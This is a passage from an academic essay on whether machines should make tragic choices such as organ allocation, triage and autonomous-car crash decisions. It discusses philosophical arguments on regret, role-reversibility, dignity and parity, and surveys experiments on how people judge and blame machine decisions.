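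The research on triage gives some reason for doubt. The models that Dickerson and colleagues tested ranked patients very differently than people did, and in *ALIGN* an instruction alone changed whom a model treated first. Someone who acts for a reason changes her mind when the relevant facts change, but not when only the wording does. A researcher could test whether a model does the same by telling it that the delay was the patient's own fault, which may reasonably change its answer. She could then restore the original story and swap the patients' names, which should not change it.

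Even if a future model passed every test of this kind, Purves and colleagues could still say that it conforms to moral reasons without caring about them, like the sociopath. No test of behaviour can settle whether it cares, which makes the objection hard to use. A patient who gets a fair decision from such a model has lost something only if it matters to her that the decision came from someone who cared. That may matter a good deal at the bedside, but it probably matters less in an office that ranks hundreds of people who will never meet the person ranking them.

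### Regret and amends

Kiener's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck, comes from the essay in which Williams introduced the term agent-regret. A passenger in the lorry may be just as sorry that the child is dead. But the driver regrets it as something he did, and he may want to do something for the family that nobody would ask of the passenger. Friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but Williams thinks they would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily.

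The argument against delegation is that if a tragic choice leaves a moral remainder, whoever made it owes the person who loses out this kind of regret and an attempt to make amends. On this view, a machine shouldn't make the choice because it can offer neither. Sparrow doubts that a machine could ever feel remorse. People recognise remorse in one another's faces and conduct, but no amount of output from a machine would settle whether it felt any.

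The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* recommends building military robots to interpret human blame and respond to it appropriately, because they will make mistakes. A car that gave cyclists more room after a complaint would reproduce one useful effect of guilt in people. But an injured cyclist may also want someone to acknowledge what happened to her, and a change in the car's settings doesn't do that.

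People can still apologise and pay compensation on the machine's behalf, but whether that is enough depends on who they are. An executive who joined the company after the crash can regret it only as the passenger does, but the engineer who chose how close the car would pass to cyclists can think "I did this", even if she chose carefully.

*Tragedies of Technology* (Grossarth and Grunwald, 2026) describes a case in which designers might feel this way. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that nobody could force open from outside. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out and deliberately crashed the plane. The regulators had assumed any threat would come from the cabin. It seems harsh to blame the people who developed the lock, but it would seem odd if they felt no more about the crash than anyone else who read the news.

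Grossarth and Grunwald also mention the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who used the idea of tragedy to question how people blamed individual engineers for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion. Engineers on such projects share control with many others and can't know all the consequences of what they do. Coeckelbergh wanted people to judge them less harshly and listen to their experience, without letting engineers or companies avoid responsibility. Less harsh judgement makes apology more likely, since an engineer who expects only punishment has a strong reason to stay silent.

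It is harder to make amends when nobody knows whom a choice harmed. The invented fleet moved its cars 20 centimetres to the right, and collisions with cyclists rose from 10 a year to 20. Each injured cyclist would have had roughly an even chance of escaping injury if the cars had stayed where they were, but nobody can tell which ten would have escaped. The company could compensate all twenty, but the engineer's regret would not be about any particular person, even though her decision certainly injured someone.

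The argument would also rule out lotteries. If only someone capable of regret may settle a tragic choice, the three sailors on the raft may not draw lots, because lots can't feel regret. Few people would forbid lotteries on this ground, so whatever settles the choice need not be able to regret it. The anonymous members of the Seattle committee could feel regret, but they never had to face the families. A better version of the argument requires someone who had a real part in the choice to answer to those who lose by it. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* draws on Coeckelbergh for a similar idea, that an account of responsibility must consider the people affected, who demand the answers. The better version allows a hospital to use a program if the hospital records who chose the program's goals and puts those people in touch with the patients.

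### Judges who could be judged

Many defences of human judgement assume that people notice errors that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect that defence to weaken as technology improves, so they offer one based on democratic equality, which would hold even if machines made better decisions. In a democracy, they argue, people who judge others should be open to judgement in return, and the two should in some real sense be able to change places. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant. Because a machine can't be one, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that the law will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

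A doctor who allocates ventilators may one day need one herself, but her software never will. A car can't become a pedestrian either. The people who choose the rule can change places with the people it affects, since legislators also cross roads and engineers also get liver disease. If reversibility is a demand on whoever makes the rule, having a machine apply the rule needn't violate that demand.

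Being able to change places in principle may not achieve much. Any member of the Seattle committee could have developed kidney failure, but they chose criteria that suited people like themselves, so they would have done rather well as candidates. A 40-year-old doctor can expect to be 80, but she won't become someone who was born with cystic fibrosis. An engineer who always drives will rarely face the risks that her software creates for cyclists. The argument therefore supports including cyclists and patients among the people who make the rules. It also counts against exemptions, such as letting a carmaker's directors travel in cars with a more protective setting than the ones they sell.

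Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, that reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A judge who sees that she might have ended up in the dock may give a lighter sentence than the rules suggest. This is a good argument about criminal courts, where mercy to one defendant needn't make another worse off. Organ allocation is different because a surgeon who takes pity on one patient and moves him up the list moves somebody else down, probably somebody she hasn't met.

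### Killed by a machine

A related objection is that it offends human dignity for a machine to select someone for death. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that many people find the idea "grotesque". They add that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a soldier is killed by a machine or by another soldier. The victim dies either way, and a pilot who drops a bomb from a great height may know no more about him than a machine would.

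Their own explanation is that soldiers take part in something like a contract. Each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only for attackers who are human and can understand what a life is worth. An army that delegates its attacks to a machine breaks this contract. If this is what is wrong with autonomous weapons, the objection doesn't extend to cars or transplants. Cyclists and patients have no such contract, because they never gave anyone permission to kill them.

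In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow thinks the case for allowing weapons to choose targets, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics usually admit, but he still finds something wrong with allowing it. He argues that respect for an enemy's humanity requires a relation between two people, even when one is trying to kill the other. The strongest form of this argument works only if the robot is the killer. If the robot is only a tool soldiers kill with, like a missile, the relation still exists, and whether the weapon is disrespectful depends largely on convention.

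The comparison with a missile mostly favours the car, because a weapon is meant to hit people and a car is meant to take its passengers somewhere. If the car brakes too late and hits a pedestrian, nobody has selected her. Swerving into a bystander to save two others comes closer to selection, but a human driver who did that deliberately would treat the bystander no better. The German court's objection to shooting down hijacked aircraft likewise concerned an order that a minister would give. Dignity therefore seems to restrict which rules people may adopt, such as a rule that ranks victims by age, much more than it restricts who or what carries them out.

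A hospital patient who misses out on treatment dies of his disease. If he complains about dignity, his complaint is more likely to concern how the hospital treats him before he dies. It was human officials who told Sarah Meredith that she wouldn't understand the score on which her life depended.

### Options on a par

Ruth Chang, a philosopher who works on hard choices, has a more technical reason for doubting that machines can make them. People usually assume that one option must be better than another, worse than it or equally good. Chang argues that two options can also be related in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par.

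Suppose Ana would gain 20 years of life from a liver. Ben would gain only 12, but he has already waited three years longer than she has. A panel of doctors considers both cases thoroughly and can't say that either patient has the stronger claim. Then the panel learns that Ana would gain 20 years and one month. If the two claims had been exactly equal, this small improvement would decide the matter. Writing $A$ for Ana's original claim, $A^+$ for the improved one and $B$ for Ben's,

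$$\text{if } A = B \text{ and } A^+ > A, \text{ then } A^+ > B.$$

Yet few people would think that one month settles it. If they are right, the claims were never equal. Neither claim was stronger, so Chang concludes they were on a par.

The test doesn't conclusively show that the two claims are on a par. Perhaps Ben's claim was slightly stronger and the panel couldn't tell, in which case an extra month for Ana would also leave the doctors unsure. Other philosophers think that "stronger" is vague, like "bald". The explanation matters to anyone designing a system, because better data or longer thought might help if the doctors are missing something, but not if the claims are on a par.

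A program that gives each patient a single score can't represent two options as being on a par, because two scores are either equal or one is greater. It will treat the extra month as decisive. Bryce Goodman argues on similar grounds that AI can't resolve some choices and shouldn't try to. Sommaggio and Marchiori (2020), in *Moral dilemmas in the AI era*, also reject the assumption that every dilemma has one right answer, and want tragedy to have a central place in how people and vehicles approach such problems. But a car still has to do something, so a designer who accepts that no answer is right must choose what it does on some other basis.

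Chang supports a proposal that machines should recognise hard choices and return them to people. Designers can make this technically possible by replacing the single score with a range. Suppose a committee agrees that a year of waiting should count for between one and four years of life. If it counts for $r$ years, Ben's claim is worth $12 + 3r$ against Ana's 20. Ben's total ranges from 15 to 24, so the program reports that neither patient wins and refers the case to a person. An extra month for Ana doesn't change that result, as Chang's test requires.

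Which cases the program flags as hard depends on what people have entered. If the committee had agreed on a range of one to two, Ben's total would never exceed 18, and the program would give Ana the liver without referring the case to a person. It also can't account for facts missing from its data, so it would treat a case as easy even if a surgeon who knew about the lost referral found it difficult. Sparrow's argument gives a deeper reason for doubting that machines can identify moral dilemmas and refer them to people. Present language models also seem badly suited to the task, since the ones Dickerson and colleagues tested seldom took the option of tossing a coin.

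It is also unclear what the person should do with a case that the machine hands back. Chang's answer is that when reasons run out, a chooser can commit to one option and so make it the one she has most reason to pursue. This is attractive for choices about one's own life, such as between two careers, because the person who commits also lives with the result. In the liver case, the doctor commits but Ben dies, and he could fairly ask why his life should depend on what kind of doctor she wants to be. A lottery between Ana and Ben would give him less reason to complain, and a machine can run one.

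Commitment makes better sense for a health service, which can decide publicly to give weight to long waits even if this means losing some years of life. In doing so it chooses what kind of institution to be, and its future patients can take part in that choice. A program can then apply the commitment. Chang's argument therefore counts against a program that silently sets how much waiting matters relative to survival, but not against one that uses a weighting people have openly adopted.

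### Whether a person should check

Requiring a person to approve what a machine proposes can't work before a crash, though all of these arguments may seem to support that compromise. A car that waited for approval would do worse than one that braked at once. LaCroix notes that the problem doesn't depend on full automation, since human reactions are too slow for split-second moral decisions. A supervisor would mainly take the blame, as Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" suggests. People can review the rule before the car is on the road and examine its crashes afterwards.

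Organ allocation leaves enough time for human review, but the reviewer also needs information that the program lacks and the power to change the result. A surgeon who can refuse a liver but not redirect it has the information and only some of the power. An appeal panel that could change a patient's priority would have both.

Even a reviewer with time and power may make matters worse. Let $e$ be the share of cases the program gets wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and $f$ the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overrules. Review reduces the number of errors only if

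$$c\,e > f(1-e).$$

Suppose the program is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors and wrongly overrules 5 percent of the correct decisions removes 6 mistakes and adds 4.5, so 8.5 remain. If she is tired and catches only 30 percent, 11.5 remain, and the hospital would do better without her. Review helps less as the program becomes more accurate. If the program is wrong in only 2 cases out of 100, the alert reviewer removes 1.2 mistakes and adds 4.9.

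A reviewer who always defers to the machine neither adds nor removes mistakes, but her signature makes it look as if somebody checked. Deference is also likely to grow with experience, since a doctor who has agreed with a program 98 times has good reason to expect to agree again. A hospital can resist this by having her record her own ranking before she sees the program's. It can also test her by slipping known errors into her caseload. If she catches 4 out of 20, her review is close to a formality. The problem doesn't arise when a program returns a case because it ranks neither patient above the other, since she then has no recommendation to defer to.

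This arithmetic applies only where there is a correct answer. There may be none in the case of Ana and Ben, and the reviewer's job is then to make a choice she can explain to whoever loses. She can't do that if she signs 200 rankings a day. A hospital that wants someone to answer to Ben has to give her few enough cases that she knows why he lost.

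## How people respond when a machine decides

Even if a hospital gives its reviewers enough time and power, public opposition could force it to withdraw its program. Calabresi and Bobbitt argue that societies abandon a procedure when people see it as an affront to something they value, and good results may not prevent this. Everyone Seattle's dialysis committee chose for treatment would otherwise have died, yet its methods drew fierce criticism. If people are just as offended when a machine chooses, a program may last no longer than a committee, even if it saves more lives.

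Psychologists have studied these reactions mainly with short invented stories. Participants read about a decision made by a person or a machine, then judge whether that person or machine should have made it, or who deserves the blame.

### Aversion to machine decisions

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, ran nine studies with Americans and Canadians on Mechanical Turk. In most of them, one group read that a person would make a life-changing decision, and another group of about 120 read that a machine would. Participants then said how much they agreed that this was appropriate, that this decider should make the decision, and that it should be forbidden from doing so. The average of these answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, measures how permissible they found it for that decider to make the decision.

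| Decision | Person decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death decisions while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, and the patient dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery, and the patient recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Drone strike, good and bad results averaged | 3.53 | 1.90 |

If we picked one person from each driving group at random, the one who had read about the computer would give the lower rating about 87 percent of the time. For the successful surgery, the figure is about 67 percent.

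In the drone story, the missile either misses a terrorist and kills four children on their way to school, or kills him and slightly injures a few bystanders. The better result raised ratings by 0.71 points on average, while having an officer rather than a machine decide raised them by 1.63. Participants were rating who should decide, so the decider mattered more than the result. Still, people disliked the procedure even when it turned out well, which is the kind of objection Calabresi and Bobbitt describe.

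A car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. This choice is less tragic than the others because only Jason stands to gain or lose. People may object more strongly, or for different reasons, when a machine sacrifices one patient for another.

Bigman and Gray think people object to machines making such decisions partly because machines seem to lack a mind. They distinguish agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel. In the parole study, participants rated the computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while they rated the human committee 3.88 and 3.70. Once the researchers took these ratings into account, the gap in permissibility between the committee and the computer shrank from 1.6 points to about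 0.6.

That analysis can't establish the direction of influence, because someone who dislikes the idea of a computer granting parole may rate its mind lower for that reason. Bigman and Gray got better evidence from another experiment, in which they varied the description of a human colonel who orders a drone strike. Participants rated him as the decision-maker at 3.27 if he was good at thinking and 2.71 if he wasn't, and at 3.24 if he had a greater capacity to feel and 2.76 if he had a lesser one. So people seem to want both capacities in whoever decides, much like the philosophers who compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopath.

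A hospital can't easily overcome this objection by making the machine friendlier. When Bigman and Gray gave the medical computer an expressive voice and had it claim to feel emotions, its average rating for experience rose from 1.14 to 1.95. But the rating for how permissible it was to let the computer decide rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with apparent feelings unsettles people enough to cancel any benefit.

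### Advice and better performance

People found the machine much more acceptable when it only gave advice. When 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's operation, 64 wanted the doctor to decide after a recommendation from the computer, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide.

These answers leave open how independent the doctor has to be. If she always followed the computer's recommendation, the 64 would have the arrangement they asked for, but Jason would still get what the computer decided. British liver patients are in a similar position, since a surgeon decides whether to operate but a score largely determines which patient she may operate on.

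A higher success rate improved people's view of the computer only when they compared it directly with a doctor. In one version of the study, 201 people chose between the two. When both had a success rate of 75 percent, 7 percent chose the computer, but when the computer's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75, 72 percent did. In another version, each participant read about only one decider, along with the average success rate for doctors. Raising the decider's rate from 75 to 95 percent made no significant difference, and the computer still scored lower than the doctor, at 2.49 against 2.94.

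A legislature comparing two systems would see both success rates, but a patient who gets a letter about a computer's decision probably wouldn't. Of people shown both rates, 28 percent still preferred the doctor, even though choosing the doctor would mean 20 more bad outcomes in every 100 decisions. A high success rate may also reassure people less about a choice with no agreed right answer, such as the one between Ana and Ben, than about Jason's operation.

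Bigman and Gray didn't test whether people object only to moral decisions by machines. The gravity of the decision may also matter. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) found that people rejected algorithms more often when the consequences were more serious. They call this a tragedy because it lowers the chance of success in the most important decisions.

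*Robo-investment aversion* (2020) distinguishes reluctance that people feel before an algorithm has done anything wrong from the distrust that follows when they watch it make a mistake. Engineers can reduce the distrust by building algorithms that make fewer mistakes, but that is less likely to satisfy someone who objected from the start.

People don't always act on such objections. In a preprint, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) point to evidence that people rely on machines too much, even when lives are at stake. The same person might tell a researcher that computers shouldn't make medical decisions and then follow a computer's recommendation at work without checking it.

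### Sacrificing one person for several

People also hold machines to a different standard. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 people, based on the trolley problem, in which a robot or a person could sacrifice one life to save several. Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the person, and blamed the robot more than the person for doing nothing. They generally thought the person was permitted to make the sacrifice, but still blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

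Malle and Scheutz confirmed the reversal in three further studies in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016). People blamed robots more for letting four people die than for sacrificing one, and blamed humans more for the sacrifice. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes over 80 randomised experiments that led to a similar conclusion, that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions.

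*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017), a study of a dilemma about a lethal military strike, offers one explanation. It found that people less readily see a machine than a human as part of a social structure, so they justify its actions differently. For instance, people can excuse a human pilot because he belongs to a chain of command and had orders.

These results are awkward for a carmaker that follows Lawlor's rule against swerving into bystanders, because people might sympathise with a driver who hit five people instead of swerving into one, but blame a car that did the same for the four extra deaths. A car that always saved the greater number might not be popular either. Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025) reports four studies, with 2,604 participants, which found that people expect machines that give moral advice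 to favour the greater good, even though they distrust advisers that do.

### Blame when a person and a machine share control

Many cars divide the driving between a person and software. With Tesla's Autopilot, the software does most of the driving and the person has to step in when it makes a mistake. With Toyota's Guardian system, the person drives and the software steps in. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) wrote stories in which such a car kills a pedestrian. Participants rated the blame and causal responsibility of each driver, human or software, from 0 to 100.

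If only the main driver or only the backup driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed the one who made it, whether that was a person or software. But when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, participants in the first two studies (786 and 382 people) rated the human's blame about 17 points higher than the software's.

People blamed the car or its maker less when a human shared the driving role. The average blame rating was 68 when software was both the main driver and the backup, 57 when a person was the backup, and 53 when a person was the main driver, although the software made the same mistake each time.

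The difference was much smaller in some of the later studies. When the drivers had to hit either one pedestrian or five, participants rated the human only 3.6 points higher than the software. In the fifth and largest study, with 2,000 people, the gap was 2.6 points. An effect of 17 points could plausibly change a jury's verdict, but an effect of 2.6 points probably wouldn't.

Awad, Levine and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient towards faulty software if they set the standard for such cars, and suggest that federal rules may be necessary. This matters most in the United States, which leaves much of the question to juries. After the crash in Tempe, a county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges, but the person on board faced a criminal charge.

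In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 people each read six stories about a mistake by a human driver or a machine. They blamed the machine more, in both simple and complex situations. People may hold machines to a high standard but partly excuse them when a human is also to blame, which would reconcile this finding with results in which people blamed software less.

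People may blame a driver who had little chance of preventing a crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), participants recognised that a driver had become less aware of the road and less able to intervene, sometimes just because his mind had wandered, but they still blamed him more than anyone else. Other studies have found that people shift responsibility to the car or its maker when the driver has no way to override the car. A company could therefore attract less blame by keeping a brake pedal that its passengers could almost never use in time. Elish had this in mind when she described users as moral crumple zones.

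### Responsibility for an autonomous machine

Danaher hopes that machines will help people break the habit of blaming whoever makes a tragic choice. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested how people assign responsibility when a machine acts alone. Their 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, read a story adapted from Sparrow. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. For half the participants the pilot was human, and for the others it was an AI system that made its own decisions.

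Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but still gave it an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, though in Japan the average was too close to the midpoint to be sure. They held the general more responsible when he sent the AI. If we randomly paired participants from the two versions, the one who read about the AI would blame the general more in about 66 percent of pairs in the United States and 70 percent in Germany.

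When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for general and pilot, they found no significant difference between the versions, though their sample could easily have missed a small one. Participants clearly still thought someone was responsible, but they shifted some of the responsibility from the pilot to the general. This resembles Di Nucci's view that managers remain responsible for what they delegate, except that participants also blamed the machine, which most philosophers consider a mistake.

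Participants held General Smith less responsible for the AI's bombing than they held a human pilot for his own. Kneer and Christen connect this with the published version of *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), in which Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found that superiors can escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. But participants held General Smith more responsible when he sent an AI than when he sent a human, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. Perhaps people are reluctant to punish someone even when they consider him responsible, or perhaps the results differ because the studies used different stories.

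Bombing soldiers who have surrendered isn't a tragic choice, since the pilot could have held fire. People might be more forgiving if every option meant that somebody would die. The experiment is evidence against the general idea that people stop blaming when a machine is used, but it doesn't show whether they would stop in the cases Danaher cares about.

### Whether delegating relieves guilt

Danaher also wants machines to spare people the pain of choosing, but strangers' ratings of blame don't measure how much pain a delegator feels. Botti and colleagues' experiments don't measure it either, because they involved neither delegation nor a machine.

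People's willingness to delegate provides some indirect evidence about whether they expect machines to relieve them of guilt. Feier and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Gogoll and Uhl in which people were strongly averse to giving an algorithm tasks that affected somebody else. They might have been keener to use the algorithm if they had expected it to relieve their guilt. But they may have feared that others would accuse them of shirking, and people who delegate reluctantly may still feel relieved afterwards.

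A direct test would give people a painful choice with real consequences for someone else, and offer a random half the option of passing it to a program. Researchers would need to compare everyone in the two halves, including those who declined the offer, because people who accept it may feel guilt more or less easily than others. They would also need to ask participants about their feelings again months later, because a doctor who is relieved on the night she hands over a decision may feel differently after meeting the patient's family.

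### Stories and real decisions

Most participants in these experiments read a paragraph or two about strangers and were often paid less than half a dollar. Bigman and Gray point out that people might react differently if their own child's life were at stake. A parent might insist on a human doctor, or might care only about the success rate.

Most of the participants also lived in rich countries. Bigman and Gray wondered whether people in Japan, who may be more used to robots, would accept machine decisions more readily. Kneer and Christen found that Japanese participants assigned responsibility much as Americans and Germans did, but didn't ask participants who should make the decision.

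Opinions may change as machines become familiar. Bigman and Gray's stories described the medical computer as a "statistics-based computer system", and people who now discuss their symptoms with a chatbot may picture something quite different. Kneer and Christen warn that people could also adapt too far and stop blaming anyone, even when a commander or company deserves blame.

Britain's liver score is a rare chance to see how people respond when a program affects their own treatment. After years of complaints, reviewers proposed changing the score but did not ask surgeons to go back to ranking patients themselves. But few people had heard of the score in its first years, so their silence then is weak evidence that they accepted it.
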